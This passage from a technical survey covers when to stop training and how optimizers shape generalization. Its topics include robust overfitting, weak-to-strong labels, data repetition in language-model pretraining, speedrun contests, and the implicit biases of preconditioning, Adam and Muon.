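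Double descent also occurs as models get larger, but *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because early stopping prevents it.

### Adversarial training

Long training clearly harms networks that have to resist deliberate attacks. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters each training image to make the network fail, and the network learns from the altered images. Its *robust error* is its error rate on images altered this way. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust error on test images reached a minimum partway through training and then rose, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. The table shows results for attacks that may change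 each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error was lowest just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. When stopped there, the standard method matched TRADES, a newer algorithm with a reported robust error of 43.4%. TRADES also depended on early stopping, since its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence. They chose the best epoch using the test set, which makes early stopping look somewhat better than it is, but not by enough to explain gaps of more than six points.

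Changing the network's size did not remove the problem, although robust error did show double descent as networks grew. None of the penalties or augmentation methods tested did better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabeled data gave lower errors at some epochs, and those results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Researchers still treat robust overfitting as a central difficulty. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is much weaker when attacks are limited to 2/255 per pixel, and that one proposed explanation for the overfitting is that adversarial training creates a form of label noise.

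A faster optimizer does not solve the problem either. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained with Muon reached about 40–44% accuracy against a combination of attacks by epochs 10 to 15, compared with 25–35% for SGD and 30–38% for AdamW, a variant of Adam. Several Muon runs still overfitted later, and the paper recommends using robust accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop.

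That measure matters because the best epoch for ordinary accuracy can be too late for robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that models that fit noisy data too closely cannot reach the lowest possible worst-case error under attack. In its simulations, the best point to stop gradient descent came considerably earlier for robustness than for ordinary prediction error.

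### Labels from a weaker model

Training labels can also come from another model that makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong pretrained language models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models often became more accurate than the models that labeled their data. For example, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the accuracy gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4-level model trained on correct labels.

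When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy on the true labels began to fall within the first epoch. Training on fresh examples doesn't prevent this. A supervisor that misreads sarcastic reviews will mislabel new ones in the same way, so the average gradient leads toward the supervisor's predictions instead of the truth. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels. Stopping at that peak requires the correct labels that the supervisor is meant to replace, so it isn't a practical rule, but it shows how much a better stopping rule could gain.

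Later theory supports this account under particular conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time, assuming the student starts from zero and learns the supervisor's useful predictions before it copies too many of the mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a well-pretrained student's error quickly falls below its supervisor's and then slowly rises back toward it, while a poorly pretrained student's error never falls below its supervisor's.

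The student can also do better without early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that early stopping works when labeled data are abundant, but that a student with a finite sample does not strictly need it. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor and the student are both linear regressions of the same kind, and the student trains to convergence without a penalty. The student can still predict better than its supervisor if it is trained on a suitable number of new inputs labeled by the supervisor.

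## Whether the answer changes when data are repeated

Once a second epoch begins, SGD follows, on average, the gradient of the empirical risk instead of the population risk. In the example of estimating a mean from values with variance 4, gradient noise typically moves the model by about 0.13 over 100 steps of size 0.01 on fresh values. If the steps cycle through the same four values instead, the error in the sample mean, typically about 1, pushes the model the same way in every pass and moves it by about 0.63.

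The user also has to choose the number of passes, K. With n examples and step size η, the training time is ηnK, so K regularizes the model as the stopping time does in gradient descent.

### When a second pass ruins the model

In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni work out how fast the harm can set in. They study convex losses that may have corners, with bounded gradients and parameters confined to a ball. From the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess risk after T steps of size η is of order

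1/(ηT) + η√T

For a single pass, the second term is only η. The table shows the difference for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. From the third row on, each row uses the best step size for its number of passes.

| Passes | Step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

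Smaller steps reduce the harm from repeating data, but matching the guarantee of a single pass then takes as many passes as there are training examples.

As in the construction that Amir and colleagues used against full-batch gradient descent, moving the parameters in some direction does not raise the loss on the sample but raises it considerably on new data. Here the number of parameters is only proportional to n, but that still allows exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. SGD cannot find the bad direction during the first pass, because which direction is bad depends on examples it has not yet drawn. By the end of that pass, the parameters can encode the whole sample, and a small extra term in the loss then moves them in the bad direction during the second pass.

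After one pass with step size 1/√n, SGD can have a nearly optimal population risk but an empirical risk that is higher by a constant, so the model does worse on its training examples than on new ones. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also show that the stability bounds for nonsmooth losses, though useless for the first pass, are tight from the second pass on.

The decline is much gentler for smooth losses, because at a constant step size, Hardt and colleagues' stability bound for smooth convex losses only doubles with the second pass. The exact worst-case rate for smooth losses on a bounded set of parameters is still an open problem.

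### When repeated examples are as good as new ones

Linear regression can give nearly the opposite result. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) assume that the variance in the i-th direction falls like i^(−a) and that the signal in that direction (the variance times the squared true coefficient) falls like i^(−b), with b between 1 and a.

The spectral filter gives a rough version of their result. Training for time t fits the directions with variance above 1/t, which are the first k = t^(1/a). The error from missing the signal in the other directions is of order k^(1−b), and the error from fitting noise is of order k/n. With a step size near 1, a single pass has a training time of about n. Further passes raise k, and the two errors balance at about n^(a/b) steps.

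For a = 2, b = 1.5 and noise variance 1, the missed signal is about 2/√k. With 10,000 examples, one pass fits about 100 directions, for an excess risk of roughly 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. The best run makes about 22 passes and fits 464 directions, for an excess risk of roughly 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. With a million examples, the best number of passes is about 100, and reusing the data cuts the excess risk from 0.064 to 0.03. The useful number of passes therefore grows with the sample size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), another analysis of linear regression, reports the same result.

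Lin and colleagues proved that, up to this limit, L steps on reused examples give an error of the same order as L steps on fresh ones. In simulations with these values of a and b, the error fell with sample size at rates close to those predicted, n^(−0.33) with reuse and n^(−0.25) without. Reuse did not help when the model was so small that its size limited the error.

Reusing data here reduces the number of examples needed, but not the computation. For a fixed amount of computation, measured as steps times parameters, one pass over a large sample and many passes over a smaller one reach the same best rate. When that product is 10¹², one pass needs 100 million examples and many passes need one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the signal is more concentrated in the high-variance directions, with b between a and a + 1, one pass with a well-chosen step size achieves the same rate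 as many passes.

The two theorems differ in several assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume squared loss, Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a linear rule plus noise, and they average over true coefficients whose signal lies mostly in high-variance directions. Gradient descent learns those directions first, and n examples are enough to estimate them well. Vansover-Hager and colleagues allow any distribution and any convex loss with bounded gradients, including a loss with corners that lead the optimizer to the worst of exponentially many similar directions. Ordinary data are unlikely to be arranged that way, so Lin and colleagues' result probably describes them better, although neither theorem covers neural networks.

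### How often a language model can reread its text

Language models usually train on fresh text, but the supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and co-authors, found that repeating text helps, with diminishing returns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that four epochs were close to lossless for the models and data they used.

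They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens when every token is new. In place of the token count they put an effective amount of data,

U · [1 + R* · (1 − exp(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 15, for instance, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

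Later experiments found that an extra epoch can be harmful, whereas under this formula it can at worst be useless. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, and its validation loss eventually rose as they added epochs. They note that the 2023 study acknowledged such cases and left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting the formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports rising loss after too many repetitions, both in fine-tuning and on general pretraining text.

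Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and measured the harm separately. They count repeated tokens as if they were new and then add an overfitting penalty. Its simplest form is

P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. An extra epoch therefore costs twice as much when the model is twice as large or the text half as long, so four epochs cannot be a universal limit. In the version that fits best, each further epoch does more damage than the last.

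They tested each formula by training the model it predicted would be best for 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Treatment of repeated text | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Diminishing value | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

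With the data fixed, the extra computation was better used to train a larger model than to make more passes over the data. The 2023 study had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice in how that study analysed its runs.

### Stronger regularization and more models

Increasing model size eventually causes overfitting too. When Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs but kept the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned the weight decay, loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and 3.2, over 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest.

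Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. Their formula predicts that the stronger setting performs better only above a certain amount of compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) kept weight decay strong and lowered validation loss further by also training the model to predict the next token from text with random gaps.

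Kim and colleagues' tuned language models still had a best number of epochs, 16 for the two smaller ones and 8 for the two larger, although Stark and Steinberger's theorem might suggest that a model with well-tuned weight decay can train for as long as one likes. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate that declines over a planned length, so each epoch count came from a separate run with its own schedule rather than from a stopping point along one run.

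They then trained several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their outputs. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than they estimated for a single regularized model of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was more overfitted than the best single model, with roughly twice as many epochs and half the weight decay. This is perhaps because such models learn different patterns and their errors partly cancel. The right amount of training therefore depends on whether the user will deploy a single model or an ensemble.

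The lowest loss under the standard recipe was 3.75. Kim and colleagues extrapolated a limit of 3.43 for ever larger regularized models and 3.17 for ever larger ensembles of them. The standard recipe would need about 2.3 and 5.2 times as much text, respectively, to match these limits. Among the models they actually trained, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the standard recipe with about 2.1 times the data, and an ensemble of five such models matched it with 3.75 times the data.

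An ensemble is slow to use, since every member has to process each input. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown by training one small model on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble. This model, with 300 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight-model ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained in the ordinary way.

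Repetition helped less when they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Extra epochs raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 34.5% to 35.8%, and stronger weight decay did not help. An ensemble of eight models scored 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% scored by a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the model trained on more data used the original settings, and reducing the batch size alone had added almost four points in the runs with 4 billion tokens.

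### Contests for speed and contests for data

Two public contests test these two kinds of progress. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* hosts the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The baseline took 45 minutes. *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that set a record, reports that the time had fallen to 95.2 seconds.

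Nearly all of the early fifteenfold speed-up came from learning as much from a fourteenth of the text. A copy of the contest's description on Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects, lists 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens at the start, so the time per token had barely changed. The argument from fresh examples supports this kind of speed-up.

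Engineering contributed more to later records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by sixteen changes, and those it lists as engineering account for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved. Aster's gain of 1.6 seconds came from faster code for the processors. These changes shorten a run without making the model learn more from its text.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reverses the rule by giving entrants 100 million tokens and ranking them by lowest validation loss. Some tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours, while another has almost no limit. The first entry had 2.7 billion parameters, used dropout and a weight decay of 1.6, and reached a loss of 3.402. Reshuffling the text every epoch, which can help only when data are repeated, lowered this to 3.376. Averaging eight models lowered the original entry's loss to 3.264.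 By late April 2026, larger ensembles and other changes had lowered the record to 3.001, using 32 processors for 68 hours.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used the same 100 million tokens to study how best to divide a given number of epochs among models. With four epochs in total, one model trained for all four reached a loss of 3.365, two trained for two each reached 3.501, and four trained for one each reached 3.687, so the first few passes lowered the loss more than extra models did. With 256 epochs in total, eight models trained for 32 each reached a loss of 3.048, which was better than sixteen trained for 16 each.

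They improved on this by saving many models from only two long runs. The learning rate in each run repeatedly rises and falls, and they save a model at every low point. After the first few cycles, each model also learns from the predictions of the one before it. A weighted average of the saved models reached a loss of 3.003 after the same 256 epochs. Raising the total to 960 epochs lowered the loss only to 2.987. The best result at 256 epochs used 128 models at once, which would be far too slow for many applications.

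### Whether the same optimizer wins both

The speedrun became known for the matrix-based optimizer Muon. When Q Labs compared optimizers over several epochs on the Slowrun's 100 million tokens, Muon also beat AdamW, SOAP and MAGMA. The same optimizer therefore led in both contests, but Q Labs reports only the ranking, not the size of the differences.

The ranking may also depend on the number of training tokens per parameter. Weights & Biases' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that Muon gives the largest speed-up at the usual Chinchilla ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, while SOAP overtakes it at eight times that ratio or more. Slowrun models are trained on very few tokens for their size. Even 32 passes over 100 million tokens give a 1.8-billion-parameter model fewer than two tokens per parameter. Muon's lead over SOAP in the Slowrun could therefore reflect this low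 ratio, and a comparison that varied only repetition might turn out differently.

The speed-up also depends on model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the speed-up of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, so its results probably exaggerate the benefit for larger models.

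The ranking of two optimizers can reverse when they are compared at equal training time instead of equal data. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. With equal data, Muon did better in every main comparison. With equal training time, it still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time in the version tested. That extra time doesn't matter in a contest with fixed data and unlimited compute, but it counts in a speedrun, so entrants there have a strong reason to write a faster version.

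On the Slowrun, changing the optimizer has helped less than changing the regularization. A variant of Muon lowered the one-hour record by 0.003 and the two-hour record by 0.009. New schedules for weight decay and learning rate then lowered them by a further 0.009 and 0.038. These are not controlled comparisons, because each entry built on the ones before it, but they suggest that once a strong optimizer is in place, more of the remaining gains come from regularization.

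A fast optimizer's lead can shrink as an image classifier makes more passes over its training data. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), networks trained on ImageNet for one epoch reached over 52% accuracy with Muon but only 30% with SGD. The gap narrowed in runs of 8 and 30 epochs, which the paper attributes to the network's capacity becoming the limit instead of the optimizer's speed. The paper also notes that SGD remains highly competitive in schedules as long as 600 epochs.

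## Whether faster optimizers find different solutions

In least squares, momentum makes the best stopping time earlier but leaves the lowest reachable risk almost unchanged. Preconditioning can change both, because it changes the path the parameters take during training. When many parameter settings fit the training data, preconditioning can also change which one training reaches.

### Fitting both directions at the same rate

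Suppose a preconditioner multiplies the gradient by p along a direction of variance s. In least squares, the fraction fitted along that direction by time t is then 1 − exp(−pst). Full preconditioning sets p = 1/s in each direction, so the model fits all directions at the same rate, and the fraction fitted in each is 1 − exp(−t).

The table applies this to the earlier two-direction example, where the variances are 1 and 0.01 and the noise variance divided by n is 0.01. Both methods use a step size of 0.5.

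| Coefficients (strong, weak) | Method | Risk after 6 steps | Best excess risk | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | Gradient descent | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 44 |
| 1 and 0.5 | Full preconditioning | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 6 |
| 0.1 and 10 | Gradient descent | 0.951 | 0.0199 | 920 |
| 0.1 and 10 | Full preconditioning | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 6 |

In the first problem, gradient descent does best when it stops after fitting only a fifth of the weak direction. The preconditioned run fits both directions at the same rate, so stopping there would leave it with only a fifth of the strong direction too. It does best after fitting about 98% of both. Its excess risk is then only 2% below the converged model's 0.0200, so preconditioning has removed nearly all the benefit of early stopping.

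In the second problem, nearly all the signal lies in the weak direction. Gradient descent and the preconditioned run reach almost the same lowest risk, but gradient descent takes about 920 steps (a training time of about 460) to get there, and the preconditioned run takes six.

Other preconditioners do better than either method. In the first problem, fitting the strong direction 21 times as fast as the weak one gives an excess risk of 0.0119. In the second, fitting the weak direction about seven times as fast as the strong one gives 0.0149. But choosing these rates requires knowing the coefficients that training is supposed to estimate.

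### Different end points

All these runs would converge to the same model, because the sample varies in both directions. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the end point can depend on the optimizer. In the earlier example, with one training input, (2, 1), and label 5, gradient descent from zero ended at w = (2, 1).

Natural gradient descent preconditions the gradient with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the parameters. In linear regression, this matrix is the covariance of the inputs. If the first feature has variance 4 in the population and the second has variance 1, natural gradient descent multiplies the first component of the gradient by ¼, leaves the second unchanged, and ends at (1.25, 2.5). A third method, sign descent, uses only the sign of each component of the gradient,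 so it moves every coefficient by the same amount at each step.

| Method | End point | Prediction for the input (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.5 |
| Natural gradient | (1.25, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | −0.83 |

All three models fit the training data exactly, and each is the smallest model that does so by a different measure of size. Gradient descent minimizes the ordinary length of w, natural gradient descent minimizes the average squared prediction over the population, and sign descent minimizes the largest coefficient. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) proved the sign descent result for a single training input in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, where they use sign descent as a simple stand-in for Adam.

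A preconditioner built from the training inputs alone can speed up training without changing the end point. In this example, the sample covariance is nonzero only along the direction (2, 1), so the run still moves along it and stops at (2, 1). To reach the natural gradient's end point, an optimizer needs information about the population, which it can estimate from unlabeled inputs.

In classification, the optimizer can change which margin training tends to maximize. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) define the margin as the smallest score for a correct training label after dividing the weights by their size. They prove that gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and Muon all favor a large margin, with a different measure of size for each. Size is the weights' ordinary length for gradient descent with momentum, the largest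 absolute weight for Adam, and the largest singular value of any weight matrix (the most any of the matrices can stretch an input) for Muon.

The proof requires a decaying learning rate and assumes that the direction of the weights converges and keeps a positive margin. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but in a neural network it need not have the largest possible margin. The theorem also does not establish which margin leads to the best predictions.

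### When natural gradient has the lower risk

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) calculates the exact risk of the converged model in linear regression with more parameters than examples, in the limit where both numbers are large. Like the analysis of early stopping, it splits the risk into variance and bias.

Natural gradient descent has the lowest variance of the preconditioners considered. With γ times as many parameters as examples and noise variance σ², its variance is σ²/(γ − 1). It therefore tends to generalize best when the labels are noisy. A target that no linear model can represent also tends to favor it, because the part that the model cannot represent acts much like noise.

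The bias depends on how the sizes of the true coefficients vary across directions. Gradient descent has the lower bias when the coefficients have the same typical size in every direction, and natural gradient descent does when they are largest in the directions where the inputs vary least. The preconditioner with the lowest bias takes large steps in the directions where the coefficients are large, so no single preconditioner has the lowest bias on every problem.

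In the earlier example of benign overfitting, there are 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions and a million weak ones. Suppose the signal lies in the strong directions. With Gaussian inputs, natural gradient descent cuts the error from fitting noise from about 0.011σ² to 0.001σ². But because it treats all directions alike, it recovers only about 0.1% of each strong coefficient, while gradient descent recovers 99%. Natural gradient descent would predict better only if the noise variance were roughly a hundred times the signal variance.

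A preconditioner between those of gradient descent and natural gradient descent can achieve lower risk than either. Amari and colleagues proved that variance increases throughout training for every preconditioner they study, so stopping early can favor gradient descent even when natural gradient descent would have the lower risk at convergence.

They also show that preconditioning can save many steps without losing accuracy. In kernel regression, a suitable mix of the two methods reaches the best possible rate in about log n steps. If gradient descent needs n^(2/3) steps, then with 10,000 examples the mix takes about 9 steps instead of 460, ignoring constants. But the right mix depends on how smooth the target is.

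Amari and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks trained on the outputs of other networks, with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs. They compared test errors once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, so incomplete training could not explain the differences. As they added label noise, test error rose faster with gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. When they estimated the Fisher matrix from fewer unlabeled images, the two methods gave more similar results, as the linear theory predicts.

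*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* found the same dependence on the signal in a network trained on 200 noisy examples. Plain gradient descent resisted overfitting better than preconditioned training when only the highest-variance input carried information, and worse when only the lowest-variance input did.

These results concern preconditioners that stay fixed or use curvature. Adam scales its updates using past gradients, and Amari and colleagues say their theory does not cover many methods of this kind.

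### Adam against stochastic gradient descent

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε. A parameter with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent and SGD make no errors on new data, while the adaptive methods Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp have error rates arbitrarily close to one half.

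A problem with 51 positive and 49 negative training examples shows how this can happen. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and two others always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that equals 1 for that example and 0 for all the others, and each negative example has five such features.

Starting from zero, Adam moves all coefficients at the same speed. Because positive examples are in a slight majority, it gives the two constant features the same positive coefficient, c, as the feature that equals the label. A positive training example then scores c + 2c + c = 4c, and a negative one scores −c + 2c − 5c = −4c, so the model fits the whole training set. A new example has private features that did not appear in training, so its score is 3c if it is positive and c if it is negative. The model therefore classifies every new example as positive, including the negative ones.

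Gradient descent gives the constant features almost no weight, because the gradients from the positive and negative examples nearly cancel. It classifies the new examples correctly.

Wilson and colleagues also compared optimizers on several deep networks of the time. The adaptive methods found solutions that generalized worse than SGD's, often significantly, even when their training performance was better. The researchers concluded that practitioners should reconsider using adaptive methods for neural networks.

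*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) attributes such rankings largely to tuning. If ε is much larger than the typical gradient, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like SGD with momentum and a step size of η/ε. (The user also has to adjust the learning-rate schedule, because Adam corrects its averages early in training.) With enough tuning for a given measure, Adam therefore cannot do worse on that measure than SGD with momentum, and this held in the paper's experiments.

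Both findings can be true. Adam with a small ε can be biased toward a worse solution than SGD, and tuning ε on validation data can remove that bias by making Adam more like SGD. The theory of margins shows the same effect. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out of their analysis and note that an earlier analysis with ε found a bias toward the ordinary margin. As training gradients shrink toward zero, any fixed ε eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and Adam turns into gradient descent.

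Later benchmarks do not separate the quality of the solution from the speed of training. AlgoPerf measures the time taken to reach a target validation score, so a winning time depends on both.

The ranking of Adam and SGD also depends on the type of network. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on photographs altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, averaged 31.9% accuracy with SGD and 28.5% with Adam. A small vision transformer averaged 49.2% with SGD and 54.1% with Adam. The 2017 advice could therefore be right for convolutional networks but wrong for transformers. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language-model comparison because it does not train those models effectively in their setting.

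### What Muon does to an update

Muon, the optimizer used in many of the speedrun records, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction of the layer's input to one direction of its output. The strength of each pattern is called its singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, then sets every singular value of the average to 1 while keeping the patterns the same.

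If one pattern has strength 3 and another 0.03, gradient descent changes the weights a hundred times as far along the first as along the second, whereas Muon changes them equally far along both. Computing the patterns exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a short sequence of matrix multiplications. Users usually train parameters such as biases and word embeddings with Adam instead.

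Muon equalizes progress between directions in the gradient, whereas full preconditioning in the two-direction example does so between directions in the inputs. Developers have used Muon to train models with up to a trillion parameters. The theorem of Qu and colleagues for a single training input shows no difference between Muon and gradient descent, because the gradient then contains only one pattern and the two methods can differ only when several patterns compete.

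### Learning every feature at once

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon is faster because it lacks a useful property of gradient descent. Under gradient descent, deep linear networks learn the stronger components of their target first, as described earlier. In a two-layer network, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s.

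They analyze a simplified Muon with exact singular values and no momentum. It learns all components at the same speed and finishes a component of strength s in time proportional to √s, so the weak ones are complete first. If the strengths are 1 and 0.01, gradient descent takes 100 times as long to learn the weak component as the strong one, while simplified Muon learns the weak component in a tenth of the time it takes to learn the strong one. They also prove that, in a simplified form of attention, gradient descent learns one attention head at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all together.

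Learning in order can help a network find structure shared by several tasks. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues built a small linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must map each number to a fixed vector. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output sources. All the pairings pass through one shared layer, which is large enough to memorize each of the 14 separately.

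SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly. SGD's mapping also worked for the 35 unseen pairings, but simplified Muon did poorly on them. Since neither method had any training error left to reduce, a longer run would not have removed this difference. SGD's shared layer used about four independent patterns, as many as the task needs, while simplified Muon's used many more.

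The full version of Muon showed a similar weakness in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. The training sequences counted forward by 1, 2 or 3 and backward by 1 or 3. After training with SGD, the network could also count backward by 2, which it had not seen in training, nearly as well as it counted forward by 2. After training with Muon, it counted backward by 2 poorly. Changing the order of the training data did not improve Muon's result, but forcing the weights to learn in sequence did.

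In another experiment, the better optimizer depended on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the digit. A network could use either the handwriting or the pixel to classify these images, but only the handwriting would help on images without the pixel. SGD relied on the handwriting for longer, and at moderate pixel brightness it reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. Muon learned both features together and came to rely more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

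An ordinary test set would not show this difference, because its images contain the same helpful pixel. The peak accuracies also come from the best point in each run, which a user could identify only by testing on images without the pixel.

These tasks are small, and their designers chose them to expose a possible weakness. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not answer the question for large models. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD, so the better solutions it finds on these tasks may be unavailable at the scale where Muon is most useful.

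### Evidence that Muon learns better features

Ruan and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion from larger networks. They gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. On the altered photographs, Muon averaged 32.2% with ResNet-18 and 55.8% with the vision transformer. It led SGD by only 0.3 points on ResNet-18, about as much as results varied between runs, but on the transformer it led Adam by 1.7 points and SGD by 6.6.

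They then froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier on top for each of four other image tasks. Networks trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy in all eight combinations of network and task, by margins ranging from about 0.1 points on satellite images to 1.7 points on car models. Language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters had lower perplexity on text with typing errors when trained with Muon than with Adam. The Muon-trained models also had lower perplexity after both kinds of model had been fine-tuned with Adam on three sets of instructions.

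Ruan and colleagues attribute these results to more varied internal features. In the vision transformer, the average effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the features span, was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues also found that features spanned more directions with simplified Muon, but in their routing task this was a sign of memorization. A higher rank can help when a later task depends on information that the first task hardly used, but it can hurt when all tasks share a simple rule.

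An optimizer that learns faster reaches a lower loss within a fixed budget, and a model with lower loss usually also does better on altered inputs and new tasks. So the main experiments do not establish that Muon finds better features at the same loss.

A theorem in the same paper does compare optimizers at equal loss, for a one-layer classifier without noise. Each class has one feature of strength a, shared by all n classes in its group, and one of strength b that is its own. Muon gives the differences between groups √(1 + a²n/b²) times as much weight as the differences within a group, while simplified Adam gives them 1 + an/b times as much. With equal strengths and 100 classes per group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for simplified Adam.

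Because Muon gives relatively more weight to distinctions within a group, it has a larger average margin than Adam at every loss level. Its average margin is also larger than gradient descent's, except at extremely low losses. The theorem concerns margins on the classes the model trains on, so it may explain Muon's robustness but doesn't bound errors on new data.

### Equal pretraining loss and unequal results

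Models with the same loss can have learned different things. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* proves this for a single ReLU neuron trained on the population risk.

The target depends equally on every input direction once each has been rescaled to unit variance. The neuron reaches the lowest population risk it can with any preconditioner. But when its starting weights are very small, gradient descent leaves it responding almost entirely to the direction of highest variance, while very strong preconditioning leaves it responding to the direction of lowest variance. Full preconditioning preserves the neuron's initial mix of directions.

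These neurons perform equally well on the original task, but a later task may depend on a direction that one of them does not respond to. In the same paper's experiments on small networks, training on a first task with full preconditioning prepared the networks better for later tasks because it did not suppress any direction.

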